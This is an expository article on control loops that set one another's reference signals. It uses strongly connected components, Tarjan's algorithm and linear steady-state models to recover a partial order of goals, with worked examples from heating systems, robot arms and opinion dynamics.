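# Recovering a partial order of goals when control loops set one another's reference signals in a cycle

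## What does it mean for one control loop to set another's goal?

A control loop senses a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats and the spinal reflexes that hold a limb steady are both control loops. Engineers call the target a setpoint or reference signal, and in everyday terms it is the loop's goal. Large machines contain many control loops, and often the output of one becomes the target of another. The second loop's goal then looks like a means to the first's, so a diagram of which loop sets which seems to show which goals serve which.

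Sometimes control loops set one another's targets in a cycle, where loop A helps set the target of loop B, and B, directly or through other loops, helps set the target of A. It is then unclear whether the goals still have a partial order, meaning a ranking without cycles in which some pairs may stay unranked. For example, two goals that both serve a third need not rank above or below each other.

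### One loop

*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) starts with the thermostat, which keeps a room at a chosen temperature even as the weather changes and people come and go. A sensor measures the room temperature. A comparator subtracts this reading from the reference, which is the setting on the dial, to get the error. The error drives a heater, and the heat is the loop's output. The heat warms the room and so changes the sensor's reading, which closes the loop.

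How well this works depends on the loop gain, the total amplification that a signal undergoes in one trip round the loop. If every part of the loop simply multiplies its input by a constant, the sensed value comes to rest at

p = G/(1 + G) · r + d/(1 + G)

where p is the sensed value, r is the reference, G is the loop gain, and d is what the sensor would read if the heater stayed off. Take a heater whose power varies smoothly, a dial at 20 °C and a house that would sit at 5 °C without heating. With a gain of 9 the room settles at 18 + 0.5 = 18.5 °C. With a gain of 99 it settles at 19.85 °C. If a cold spell then takes ten degrees off the unheated temperature, the first room loses a full degree and the second loses a tenth of one. At high gain the reference determines the temperature almost alone, and the weather hardly matters.

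A small error remains in both rooms. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, a review of industrial practice, writes that controllers in process plants had the same problem in the 1920s. The solution was integral action, which keeps changing the controller's output while any error remains, so the loop settles only when the error is zero.

Nothing inside the loop determines r, the reference in the equation. William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, thought that behavioural scientists had missed this. They took "input" on an engineer's diagram to mean a sensory stimulus. *The Dispute Over Control Theory* (Powers, 1993) explains that the word there means the reference, through which a user tells the system what value to maintain. The thermostat will hold a room at 12 °C as readily as at 20 °C. Its reference may come from a person turning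 the dial, a constant fixed at the factory, or another control loop.

### Two loops in cascade

In a house with hot-water radiators, two control loops can regulate the heating together. The outer loop senses the room temperature and outputs a target water temperature. The inner loop takes that target as its reference, senses the water temperature, and turns the burner up or down. The outer loop affects the burner only by changing this reference. Suppose it sets the reference to 40 °C plus 5 °C for every degree the room is below the dial setting. With the dial at 20 °C and the room at 18 °C, the water reference is 50 °C. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 17 °C, the reference rises to 55 °C.

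Engineers call this arrangement cascade control, and Skogestad counts it among the three main inventions of process control. The inner loop corrects local disturbances early. If the gas pressure falls and the water starts to cool, the inner loop restores the water temperature before the room has changed much. A high-gain inner loop also keeps the water close to the temperature set by the outer loop, even if the burner responds unevenly. Both benefits require the inner loop to be sufficiently faster than the outer one.

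A cascade can have more than two controllers. In Skogestad's example of a distillation column, a controller for product composition sends a temperature setpoint to a second controller, which sends a flow setpoint to a third, which moves a valve. The composition setpoint may come from a unit further down the plant. Skogestad writes that setpoints at the lowest level of such a plant are either constant or come from the layers above.

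### Powers's hierarchy

Powers proposed that animals and people work in the same way. A spinal reflex resists any push that would change the position of a limb, so it ought to resist the brain's attempts to move the limb too. In Powers's account, the brain changes the reflex's reference, and the reflex itself then moves the limb. This is simpler than supposing that the brain switches the reflex off before each movement and on again afterwards. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) extends this idea to a hierarchy of six orders of control loops. Each order sets the references, and so the goals, of the order below, whose loops use their own machinery to reach them.

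*Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) uses a soldier standing at attention to illustrate the step from one level of control to two. A sideways push of one kilogram should lift a slack arm by about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves by one degree, so some loop must be controlling its position. The soldier then points at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. A second loop keeps the finger pointed at the helicopter. The position loop does not oppose the drift because the pointing loop produces it by changing the position loop's reference.

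Powers connects this structure with two ordinary questions. Asking why the soldier raises an arm leads up a level, to the goal of pointing at the helicopter, and asking how the soldier points leads down a level, to controlling the position of the arm. The psychologist William Baum, in a reply that the volume reprints, noted that Karl Lashley had already argued for a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. Powers added a mechanism by which one goal could set another.

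The evidence is best at the bottom of the hierarchy. In a 1960 demonstration, a person holds out an arm and is told to swing it down as soon as an experimenter pushes it downward. When pushed, the arm first springs back up and only then swings down. Recordings of muscle activity show that the upward movement is an active response. Powers and colleagues explain that the fast loop restores the old position before the slower loop can change the fast loop's reference.

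*The Hierarchical Behavior of Perception* (Marken, 1991) describes a second experiment, in which people used a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target. When the experimenters secretly reversed the direction in which the mouse moved the cursor, people pushed the wrong way for about half a second, exactly as a single-loop model did, and then recovered. This is good evidence for a fast process inside a slower one, but weaker evidence that the slow process works by setting references. A new reference would not have corrected for the reversal, because recovery required a change in how the fast loop responded to error.

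There is much less evidence for the higher levels. The 1960 paper admits to having no clear demonstration of the sixth order, which deals with things like personality or a scientific discipline. Powers later proposed eleven levels, which Marken's 1991 paper lists. *Exploring the Hierarchy* (Marken, 2021) still calls the hierarchy an assumption of the theory, one that two lines of research set out to test.

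The hierarchy also doesn't explain where goals ultimately come from. Powers concedes that adding a level only moves the question up by one. In the 1960 paper, noise or a learning process that randomly rewires the system sets the highest references. By 1973 Powers held that the highest references were inherited conditions for survival.

### The control graph

The control graph is a diagram with one node for each loop and an arrow from A to B whenever A's output helps set B's reference. B serves A, so the arrow runs from the end to the means. In the heated house, a single arrow runs from the room loop to the water loop. Two arrows leave the soldier's pointing loop because it must set both the horizontal and the vertical position of the arm. A node can receive several arrows, as the water loop would if a frost-protection loop could also raise the water temperature.

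The control graph omits any influence that does not change a loop's reference. Warm water heats the room and the room loop senses the result, so the water loop influences the room loop. But this does not change the room loop's reference, so the control graph has no arrow from the water loop to the room loop. The signal graph shows every causal influence, including sensing and effects through the environment. Even the simplest cascade therefore has a cycle in its signal graph, but not in its control graph.

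The reference of a loop can have more than one source, and it helps to split it:

reference of B = own standard of B + contributions from other loops

A loop's own standard is the part of its reference that no other loop in the network sets. In the heated house, the water reference of 50 °C consists of an own standard of 40 °C, which the installer chose, and a contribution of 10 °C from the room loop. The room loop's reference of 20 °C is entirely its own standard. This split is well defined only when contributions are added together. Industrial controllers sometimes use a selector, which passes on only the largest or smallest of several signals, so each source's share depends on which signal is selected at the time.

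### Terminal and instrumental goals

People commonly distinguish terminal goals, which they hold for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they hold because these serve something else. The control graph suggests a way to make this distinction based on how the loops are connected. A loop's goal is terminal if no other loop sets its reference, instrumental if the reference comes entirely from other loops, and mixed if the reference combines the loop's own standard with contributions from other loops, as in the water loop above.

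This reading gives sensible results in a network without cycles. If we follow the arrows backwards from any loop, from means to end, we must eventually stop, because the number of loops is finite and none can appear twice. We can stop only at a loop whose goal no other loop sets, so every chain of "why?" ends in a terminal goal.

Calling a loop terminal or instrumental is an interpretation of the wiring, and it depends on what the graph includes. The room loop is terminal if the graph contains only the heating system. If the graph also includes the person who turns the dial to keep a baby warm, the room loop becomes instrumental, even though the heating hasn't changed. This interpretation would also count a reference that comes from random noise as a terminal goal. Philosophers who write about ends usually mean more by "for its own sake" than that no other loop sets the goal.

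A loop's own standard can also mislead, because changing it may have no lasting effect. Suppose the house needs water at 50 °C to keep the room at 20 °C, and the room loop has integral action, so it adds whatever the water loop's own standard lacks. If the installer raises that standard from 40 °C to 45 °C, the room loop's contribution falls from 10 °C to 5 °C and the water still settles at 50 °C.

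Despite these difficulties, the reading is still usable with some care. A cycle is a more serious problem, because tracing back from means to end may never stop.

Bilateral control of robot arms is close to the smallest possible case, in which two loops set each other's goals. A person moves one arm, the leader, and a second arm, the follower, copies it, while the leader lets the person feel what the follower is touching. *Stability and Transparency in Mixed Reality Bilateral Human Teleoperation* (2024) describes one of the earliest versions, which sends the operator's motion to the follower and the follower's position back to the operator's device. The device then applies a force that grows with the gap between the two positions. The controller in *ILBiT* (2024) is more elaborate and aims to match both the joint angles and the forces of the two arms. *Hierarchical Proportion Models for Motion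 Generation via Integration of Motion Primitives* (2026) writes the position goal as the leader's angle minus the follower's angle equals zero. The fit with the control graph is loose, because each arm takes its reference from the other's measured angle and not from the other's controller output.

In practice the operator's hand decides where both arms go. Without it, two ideal loops that each take the other's position as their entire reference would have no error with both arms at 30 degrees, or with both at 75. At 30 degrees, the follower is there because the leader is, and the leader is there because the follower is. By the reading above, both goals are instrumental, and the network contains no terminal goal for them to serve. Giving each loop a standard of its own makes both of them mixtures, but still does not determine which one serves the other. Something else about the loops might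 rank them, such as how quickly each settles, how strongly each affects the other, or how they connect to the rest of the network. If nothing does, the remaining question is how much order the goals around them can still have.

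## How is a tangled network of loops reduced to an ordered one?

When two loops set each other's references, the control graph can't show which of them serves the other. The rest of the network may still have an order. The standard way to find it in graph theory is to put all the loops that lie on a common cycle into one group, then rank the groups.

Take six loops whose control graph has these arrows:

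1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→2, 3→5, 6→5

Loop 1 helps set the reference of loop 2. Loops 2, 3 and 4 set one another's references in a cycle. Loops 3 and 6 together set the reference of loop 5.

### Reachability and components

One loop reaches another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Loop 1 reaches loops 2, 3, 4 and 5, although its only arrow goes to loop 2. Each arrow runs from end to means, so if A reaches B, then B serves A, directly or through other loops. By convention, every loop also reaches itself, along a path with no arrows.

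Reachability is also transitive. If A reaches B and B reaches C, then A reaches C, because the two paths join up. A relation with these two properties is a preorder. A partial order also requires that two different items never reach each other, and loops 2 and 3 break this rule. Csikos (2026), in *A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)*, proves that reachability is a partial order exactly when the graph has no cycles.

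The solution is to rank loops 2, 3 and 4 together as one group. Two loops are mutually reachable if each reaches the other. Every loop is mutually reachable with itself, and the relation holds in both directions. It is also transitive, meaning that if A and B reach each other, and B and C reach each other, then A and C reach each other. A relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, which divides a collection into groups, called equivalence classes, with each item in exactly one group. Here the groups are called strongly connected components, or components for short. The six loops form four components: {1}, {2,3,4}, {5} and {6}. A loop that lies on no cycle is a component by itself.

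Shrinking each component to a single node and keeping only the arrows between components gives the condensation, which here has three arrows: {1}→{2,3,4}, {2,3,4}→{5} and {6}→{5}.

The condensation contains no cycles. If two different components P and Q lay on a cycle, a path would lead from some loop in P to some loop in Q, and another would lead back. Since every loop in a component can reach every other loop in it, every loop in P could then reach every loop in Q, and vice versa, so P and Q would be the same component.

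Reachability between components is therefore a partial order. Loop 1 ranks above the cycle, and the cycle ranks above loop 5. Loop 6 also ranks above loop 5 but is unranked against loop 1 and the cycle, because no path links it to them in either direction.

The six loops make 15 pairs. Eight of these are ranked, three lie inside the cycle, and four pair loop 6 with a loop it neither reaches nor serves. Loops 2 and 3 are unranked because each serves the other. Loop 5 serves both loop 1 and loop 6, but those two are unranked because neither serves the other. A single list from top to bottom would hide which pairs are unranked and why. The wiring also gives no reason to choose among the three lists that fit the arrows, which place loop 6 before loop 1, between loop 1 and the cycle, or between the cycle and loop 5.

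A source component is one that no arrow enters from outside. In a network with cycles, tracing back from component to component always ends at a source component, just as every chain of "why?" in a network without cycles ends at a loop whose reference signal no other loop sets. For example, the chain from loop 5 leads back to loop 6 and, through the cycle, to loop 1.

If we delete loop 1, the component {2,3,4} keeps the same members and internal arrows, but no arrow now enters it from outside, so the cycle becomes a source component. One chain of "why?" questions from loop 5 then ends in a cycle of three goals, each set by another loop in the cycle.

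### Tarjan's algorithm

You can find the components of six loops by eye, but a network with thousands of loops needs an algorithm. The standard one is from Tarjan's *Depth-First Search and Linear Graph Algorithms* (1972). Earlier methods found a cycle, marked its nodes as belonging together, and searched again, so they could relabel the same nodes many times as small components merged into larger ones. Tarjan's algorithm finds every component in one pass, without merging any.

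It uses depth-first search, which always continues from the most recently reached node that still has unexplored arrows. It also keeps a stack, a pile from which only the top item can be removed. Applied to control loops, it works as follows:

1. Start at any loop. Number the loops in the order in which the search reaches them, and put each new loop on the stack.
2. Give each loop a second number, its low-link, which starts out equal to its own number.
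3. If an arrow leads to a loop that already has a number and is still on the stack, compare that number with the low-link of the loop the arrow came from. Keep the smaller one as the low-link. If the arrow leads to a loop that has left the stack, ignore it.
4. When a loop has no unexplored arrows left, check whether its low-link still equals its number. If so, remove everything from the top of the stack down to and including this loop. These loops are one component.
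5. Go back to the loop from which the search came. If the finished loop has a smaller low-link, copy it.
6. If the search runs out of arrows and some loops still have no number, start again from one of them.

Starting at loop 1, and following 3→4 before 3→5, the search happens to give each loop a number equal to its name.

| What happens | Low-link | Stack afterwards | Component found |
|---|---|---|---|
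| Reach loops 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn | each equals the loop's number | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Follow 4→2 and find loop 2 on the stack | loop 4 falls to 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Finish loop 4 and go back to loop 3 | loop 3 falls to 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Follow 3→5 and finish loop 5 | loop 5 stays at 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {5} |
| Finish loop 3, then loop 2 | loop 2 stays at 2 | 1 | {2,3,4} |
| Finish loop 1 | loop 1 stays at 1 | empty | {1} |
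| Start again at loop 6 and ignore 6→5 | loop 6 stays at 6 | empty | {6} |

If a loop's low-link is smaller than its own number, the loop has a path back to an earlier loop in the same component. Only the first loop the search reaches in each component has no such path, so its low-link stays equal to its number. The search uses this equality to identify that loop and take the whole component off the stack.

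The last row of the table shows why the algorithm ignores arrows to loops that have left the stack. Loop 5 has a smaller number than loop 6 but cannot reach it. If the algorithm counted the arrow 6→5, it would lower the low-link of loop 6 to 5 and fail to recognise {6} as a component.

The search also orders the components, because it completes each one after every component below it. Here the order is {5}, {2,3,4}, {1}, {6}. The reverse of this order is one of the three lists that fit the arrows.

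Each loop enters and leaves the stack once, and the search follows each arrow once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of loops plus the number of arrows. Tarjan notes that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, since any method must look at every loop and every arrow. The computer scientist Pearce later reduced the algorithm's memory use, and the scientific computing library SciPy includes this version.

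### Which arrows to include

Tarjan's algorithm works on any directed graph, whatever the arrows mean. To rank goals, it has to run on the control graph. Running it on the signal graph gives a very different result.

Even the cascade in the heated house is a cycle in the signal graph, because the room loop senses warmth from the water. Both loops are therefore in the same component, and neither ranks above the other.

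The dial, the weather and the gas pressure are all source components of the signal graph. All three influence the heating and the heating influences none of them, so they all rank above it. This ranking is correct for causes but not for goals, because the heating does not serve the weather.

The graph must therefore exclude arrows that stand for sensing or for effects through the environment. It must also exclude any influence that changes the strength or direction of a loop's response to its error. The recovery from the reversed mouse in Marken's experiment involved such an influence.

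It can be hard to tell which arrows set references. Let r be a loop's own standard, p its sensed value, and s a signal from another loop. Then

error = (r + s) − p = r − (p − s)

Adding s to the reference has the same effect on the error as subtracting s from the sensor's reading. Suppose the water is at 45 °C, the water loop's own standard is 40 °C, and the room loop contributes s = 10 °C. Adding s to the reference gives an error of 50 − 45 = 5 °C, and subtracting it from the reading gives 40 − 35 = 5 °C, so the burner responds identically. But in the first case the room loop has raised the water loop's goal to 50 °C, while in the second it has left the goal at 40 °C and distorted the measurement. The control graph has an arrow from the room loop to the water loop only in the first case, so the error alone is not enough to determine whether the two loops are ranked.

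The same algebra can introduce a false cycle. Suppose the house would sit at 5 °C without heating and is now at 18 °C, so the radiators contribute 13 °C. With the dial at 20 °C, the room loop's error is 20 − 18 = 2 °C. We could also write this as (20 − 13) − 5 = 2, as though the loop compared the unheated temperature of 5 °C with a reference of 7 °C. Because that reference depends on the radiators' contribution, the water would appear to set it, and the control graph would contain a cycle.

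The definition of a control loop rules out this second description. A control loop acts to bring what it senses to its reference, but heating cannot change the temperature the house would have without heating. The definition does not settle the earlier case, because the burner changes the sensor's reading whether the contribution goes to the reference or to the sensor. To settle it, we need access to the signals before they combine. For example, a display wired to the same sensor signal as the comparator would show 45 °C if the contribution went to the reference and 35 °C if it went to the sensor.

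### The effect of one false arrow

Even if the diagram uses the right kind of arrow, one false arrow can erase the whole order. In a chain of 100 loops, each setting the reference of the next, every loop ranks above all those further down, which gives 4,950 ranked pairs. If a false arrow is added from the bottom loop to the top one, every loop can reach every other, so the chain becomes one component with no ranked pairs, even though 99 of the diagram's 100 arrows are correct.

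A false arrow from a lower loop B to a higher loop A merges A and B with every loop on any path from A to B. In the six-loop network, a false arrow 5→1 merges loops 1 to 5, which erases seven of the eight true rankings. It also creates four false rankings. Loop 6 reaches loop 5 and, through the false arrow, now reaches loops 1 to 4, so it appears to rank above them.

A wrongly added arrow does not always do this much damage. The six-loop network has room for 24 more arrows. Eight of them would leave the order unchanged, because they run inside the cycle or follow an existing ranking. Another eight would add false rankings by connecting loop 6 to loops it is not ranked against. The remaining eight point upwards and would merge components.

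A missing arrow causes the opposite problem. If we overlook 4→2, the cycle disappears and the condensation ranks loop 2 above loop 3, and loop 3 above loop 4. This error may be harder to notice than a false merger because the result looks like an ordinary hierarchy.

Removing as few arrows as possible until no cycle remains can delete a correct arrow and keep a false one. The network with the false arrow 5→1 has two cycles, 2→3→4→2 and 1→2→3→5→1. Both use the arrow 2→3, so removing it alone breaks both. But 2→3 was correct, and the remaining false arrow ranks loop 5 above loop 1, the reverse of the true order.

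The smallest number of arrows to remove may still be useful for describing a network as a whole. Csikos points out that one small feedback loop is enough to make an otherwise perfectly ordered network of millions of nodes cyclic, and therefore proposes a score for how close a network is to having no cycles. One of the score's four parts is an estimate of that smallest number. Two of the four parts ignore pairs of nodes with arrows in both directions, so they would miss the cycle between the two robot arms, which is the kind that matters here.

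In *Strong connectivity in real directed networks*, Rodgers, Tiňo and Johnson (2023) studied how easily large components form in food webs and in neural, metabolic, trade and social networks. They gave each node a level, using a score that also works for networks with cycles, and called an arrow backward if it did not lead to a higher level. Removing the backward arrows broke up the large component but left the network as a whole connected. They estimate that a giant component forms once there is more than about one backward arrow per node, on average. If nodes have ten connections each, that means more than a tenth of the arrows point backward. They say this is why food webs can have many connections and still have only very small components.

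The estimate is an average over many possible networks with the same overall features, so it can be wrong for a particular network with a single badly placed arrow, like the arrow that ran the whole length of the chain.

### How much order real networks have

Condensation can also show how much of a network can be ordered. Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues (2013), in *On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks*, condensed 125 real networks and described each with three numbers.

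Orderability is the share of nodes that lie on no cycle. In the six-loop network these are loops 1, 5 and 6, so the orderability is 3/6 = 0.5.

Feedforwardness also takes account of where the cycles are. For each path that starts at a source component, divide the number of components on the path by the number of original nodes they contain, then average over all such paths. The six-loop network has three:

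- {1}→{2,3,4} gives 2/4 = 0.5
- {1}→{2,3,4}→{5} gives 3/5 = 0.6
- {6}→{5} gives 2/2 = 1

The average is 0.7. Cycles near the top lower it more, because more paths pass through them. For example, in a chain made of a three-loop cycle and two single loops, the feedforwardness is 0.55 with the cycle at the top and 0.8 with the cycle at the bottom, although the orderability is 0.4 in both cases.

Treeness measures whether the condensation branches out or narrows along its arrows. It compares how uncertain the path is going down from the top with how uncertain it is going back up from the bottom. It ranges from 1, for a tree that branches from one top node to many, to −1, for the same tree upside down. The six-loop network scores −1/3 because two source components lead down to a single loop at the bottom.

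The map of cell divisions in a roundworm came close to a perfect hierarchy, with a treeness of 0.95 and the maximum of 1 on the other two measures. Most of the other networks fell into four groups:

- Metabolic, neural and word networks, along with some social ones, had low orderability. Many had a large component in the middle, with some nodes leading into it and others leading out.
- Electronic circuits and software had few cycles or none.
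- Gene regulation networks had high orderability, but their few small cycles were near the top.
- Food webs had an orderability of about 0.25, so roughly three quarters of their nodes were on cycles.

The first two groups looked much like random networks with a similar number of connections. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues conclude that hierarchical order may often be a by-product of how networks grow rather than a result of selection for it.

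A stricter comparison in the paper's appendix weakens this conclusion somewhat. The researchers randomly rewired each real network while keeping the number of connections at each node. Most of the real networks had fewer nodes on cycles than their rewired versions, but the difference shrank when the rewiring also kept the numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows at each node.

These results do not directly concern goals. The arrows in the 125 networks stand for many different relations, such as one species feeding another or one file using another, and the measures ignore how strong or fast each influence is. The results do show how quickly order disappears when arrows have no preferred direction. The paper derives a formula for the orderability of large random networks, which gives about 0.35 when each node has on average two arrows in and two out, and about 0.11 with three in and three out.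 By this estimate, if control loops set one another's references at random, and each set the references of three others on average, nearly nine in ten would end up in a single component.

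## What do loops inside a cycle lose, and what do they keep?

A control loop on a cycle cannot be ranked above or below the other loops in its component, because every loop in the component serves every other. Corominas-Murtra and colleagues write that the members of such a component "cannot be intrinsically ordered". The number of arrows doesn't change this, so a loop that sends arrows to ten other members and receives only one still serves all ten.

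A loop in a cycle keeps its rank relative to loops outside the component. It can also keep a standard of its own, which can affect where every loop in the component settles.

### The rank of the group

Control engineers use the same grouping to split up systems too large to design in one piece, such as power grids. Bakule and Lunze, in *Decentralized Design of Feedback Control for Large-Scale Systems*, call the members of such a group strongly coupled. "Strongly" refers only to the existence of paths between them, so two subsystems can be strongly coupled even if they barely affect each other.

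All loops in a component have the same rank relative to any loop outside it. In the cycle {2,3,4} of the six-loop network, only loop 3 has an arrow to loop 5, but loops 2 and 4 also rank above loop 5 because they reach it through loop 3.

We can therefore call a whole component terminal or instrumental. A source component is terminal as a group, since no loop outside it sets any of its references. A component that receives an arrow from outside is instrumental as a group, though perhaps only partly, because its members can also have standards of their own. The whole cycle serves loop 1, even though the arrow from loop 1 goes only to loop 2. If we delete loop 1, the cycle becomes terminal as a group, but each goal in it still serves the other two.

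*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes models in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of the people who influence them. In the basic model, opinions in a source component develop independently of the rest of the network. Much of the mathematics carries over to control loops if we replace opinions with reference signals.

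### A linear model

Suppose that each loop's reference is its own standard plus a fixed multiple of each reference that helps set it. For all the loops together,

r = b + Wr

where r is the list of references, b is the list of own standards, and W is a table of coupling weights. The entry in row i and column j of W is the weight of the arrow from loop j to loop i, or zero if there is no such arrow. Moving Wr to the left gives (I − W)r = b, and so

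r = (I − W)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets*, use the same equation for variables that cause one another in cycles, with outside disturbances in place of own standards.

The model describes steady states, so its numbers represent lasting effects. In the heated house, turning the dial up by 1 °C at first raises the water reference by 5 °C. The room then warms and the room loop's error shrinks. If the heat from the radiators is proportional to the difference between water and room temperature, the water reference settles about 2.05 °C above its old value. The coupling weight is therefore 2.05, not 5. If the installer raises the water loop's own standard by 1 °C, the room also warms a little, the room loop contributes less, and the water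 reference settles only 0.41 °C higher. So b must represent the lasting contribution of a loop's own standard, which can be smaller than the number on the controller. The model also measures every reference from a baseline, which absorbs constant influences such as steady weather.

If the weights are small enough, the inverse is the infinite sum I + W + W² + W³ + ⋯. W contains the effects of single arrows, and Wᵏ contains the effects of paths with k arrows, including paths that go round a cycle several times. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that, if no weight is negative, an entry of Wᵏ is positive exactly when a path of k arrows joins the two corresponding loops.

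In this example, every arrow in the six-loop network has a weight of 0.5. The table shows how much each loop's reference changes when one loop's own standard rises by 1.

| | b₁ | b₆ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ | b₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₆ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0.571 | 0 | 1.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0 |
| r₃ | 0.286 | 0 | 0.571 | 1.143 | 0.286 | 0 |
| r₄ | 0.143 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 1.143 | 0 |
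| r₅ | 0.143 | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 1 |

The table lists each component before the components it reaches. In this order, the loops in the cycle form a square block of positive entries. Every entry to the right of that block is zero because loop 5 does not influence the cycle. This shape is called block triangular, and W has it too in the same order. Influence between components runs only one way, so the standards of loops 2, 3 and 4 affect loop 5 but not loop 1.

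The same is true of instability. A network is stable if its references return to the same values after a temporary disturbance. Duan, Jafarpour and Bullo prove in *Graph-Theoretic Stability Conditions for Metzler Matrices and Monotone Systems* (2019) that a linear network without negative weights is stable exactly when each of its components is stable. If the references in the cycle grew without limit, loop 5's reference would too, but loops 1 and 6 would be unaffected.

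### Influence inside a cycle

Two loops are enough to show what happens inside a component. Suppose that A and B set each other's references as follows:

r_A = b_A + 0.1 r_B

r_B = b_B + 0.8 r_A

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r_A = b_A + 0.1 b_B + 0.08 r_A, so 0.92 r_A = b_A + 0.1 b_B. Dividing by 0.92, and then using the result to find r_B, gives

r_A = 1.087 b_A + 0.109 b_B

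r_B = 0.870 b_A + 1.087 b_B

The 0.08 is the loop product, 0.8 × 0.1. If A's own standard rises by 1, the change travels to B and back, adding 0.08, then 0.0064, and so on, for a total of 1.087.

Each loop's reference depends on its own standard and the other loop's, so neither loop simply passes on the other's goal or is free of it. If both standards are 10, A's reference settles at 11.96 and B's at 19.57. B depends more on A than A does on B, if the two references are in comparable units.

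This dependence is general. *Convergence of Bi-Virus Epidemic Models with Non-Linear Rates on Networks* (2022) quotes a standard matrix result which implies that, in a stable component without negative weights, every entry of (I − W)⁻¹ is positive. Every own standard in the component therefore affects every reference in it, because a path leads from each member to every other and every path adds a positive amount. The effect can be tiny, though. In a ring of ten loops with weights of 0.1, a standard crosses nine arrows to reach the last loop, and only about a billionth of it remains.

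Negative weights can remove an effect altogether. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills directly raise the risk of thrombosis but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects are equally large, the pills and thrombosis appear unrelated.

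The same can happen in a cycle of control loops. Suppose that

r_A = b_A + 0.4 r_C

r_B = b_B + 0.5 r_A

r_C = b_C + 0.6 r_B − 0.3 r_A

The path from A to C through B contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the direct arrow contributes −0.3. The two cancel, leaving r_C = b_C + 0.6 b_B. A's own standard has no effect on C at steady state, even though A has an arrow to C and all three loops are in one component.

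Exact cancellation requires exactly matched weights, but near-cancellation also matters in practice. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that this is because limited data give only an estimate of a relationship, so a very weak one is hard to tell from none. A researcher who tested A's effect on C could easily miss the arrow.

### When own standards fix the references

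The loop product determines whether the loops' own standards set where a cycle settles. There are three cases for a single cycle with positive weights, assuming each reference moves gradually towards the value given by its equation.

Duan and colleagues prove that such a cycle is stable exactly when **the loop product is below 1**. The loops' own standards then determine where every reference settles, whatever its starting value. If no loop has an own standard, all the references settle at zero. In the pair above, each trip round the cycle leaves 8% of a change, so a reference of 10 would come back as 0.8 and then as 0.064. A stable source component therefore needs at least one own standard to hold any goal away from the baseline.

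When the loop product is exactly 1 and the loops have no standards of their own, their history determines their references. For example, the two ideal robot arms that copy each other can rest at any angle they share. If one starts at 30 degrees and the other at 75, and both move equally quickly, they meet at 52.5 degrees. If one moves more slowly, they meet nearer to where the slower one started.

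This result depends on the arms moving gradually. If each arm instead jumped to the other's last position, they would swap 30 and 75 forever. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe the same behaviour in opinion models where people update in steps and the lengths of all cycles share a divisor greater than 1.

Their tutorial also shows that members of a cycle can have unequal influence when history determines the outcome. In one example, three people repeatedly average the opinions they hear, including their own. The person in the middle hears everyone, while the other two hear only themselves and the middle person, so all three depend on one another. They end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting opinions, with a weight of 3/7 for the middle person and 2/7 for each of the others.

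A small error in the loop product breaks this second case. If the product is 0.99, the references slowly fade to zero, and if it is 1.01, they slowly grow. In *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, Khona and Fiete (2021) discuss the same problem in brain circuits that store a value as a level of activity. Activity in these circuits decays by itself, so feedback between the neurons must exactly cancel the decay to hold the activity steady. *A simple mechanism for balancing at the border of instability* describes a rule that could adjust the feedback automatically, but the rule works only if its settings match the range of activity the circuit has to hold.

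The loops' own standards can also stop such a cycle from settling. Suppose the first arm's reference is the second arm's angle plus a standard of 1 degree, and the second arm's reference is the first arm's angle plus a standard of 1 degree. Both angles would keep rising until something stopped them. If the second arm's standard were minus 1 degree instead, the two standards would be compatible and the first arm would stay 1 degree above the second, but the angles themselves would still depend on the arms' history.

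The result is different if one arm has a standard of its own and only partly copies the other. Suppose the follower's reference gives 10% weight to a fixed angle of 60 degrees and 90% to the leader's angle, while the leader copies the follower completely. The loop product falls to 0.9, and both arms settle at 60 degrees, although that angle has only 10% weight in the follower's reference and none in the leader's.

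Opinion researchers call this arrangement the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people can remain partly attached to their initial opinions. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states that, if the whole group is one strongly connected component and at least one person is attached, opinions settle at weighted averages of the initial ones. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) shows that, when opinions settle like this, only the initial opinions of the attached people affect the outcome; the others pass on influence without adding a standard of their own.

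**Loop product above 1.** The references grow in magnitude until something saturates (reaches a limit). Suppose r_A = b_A + 2 r_B and r_B = 0.8 r_A, so the loop product is 1.6. With b_A = 1, the steady-state formula gives r_A = −1.67. This solves the equations, but the cycle will not settle there because any small departure grows.

If both references are limited to between −100 and 100, the cycle can settle with A at 100 and B at 80, or with A at −100 and B at −80, depending on where the references start. To move the cycle from the lower state to the upper one, A's own standard, b_A, must rise above 60. The cycle then stays in the upper state until b_A falls below −60. So for any value of b_A between −60 and 60, the cycle's state depends on its history.

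This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. *A dynamical memory with only one spiking neuron* (2025) describes it in a single neuron that excites itself. The neuron starts firing when the input current rises to a certain level, and stops only after the current falls to a lower level.

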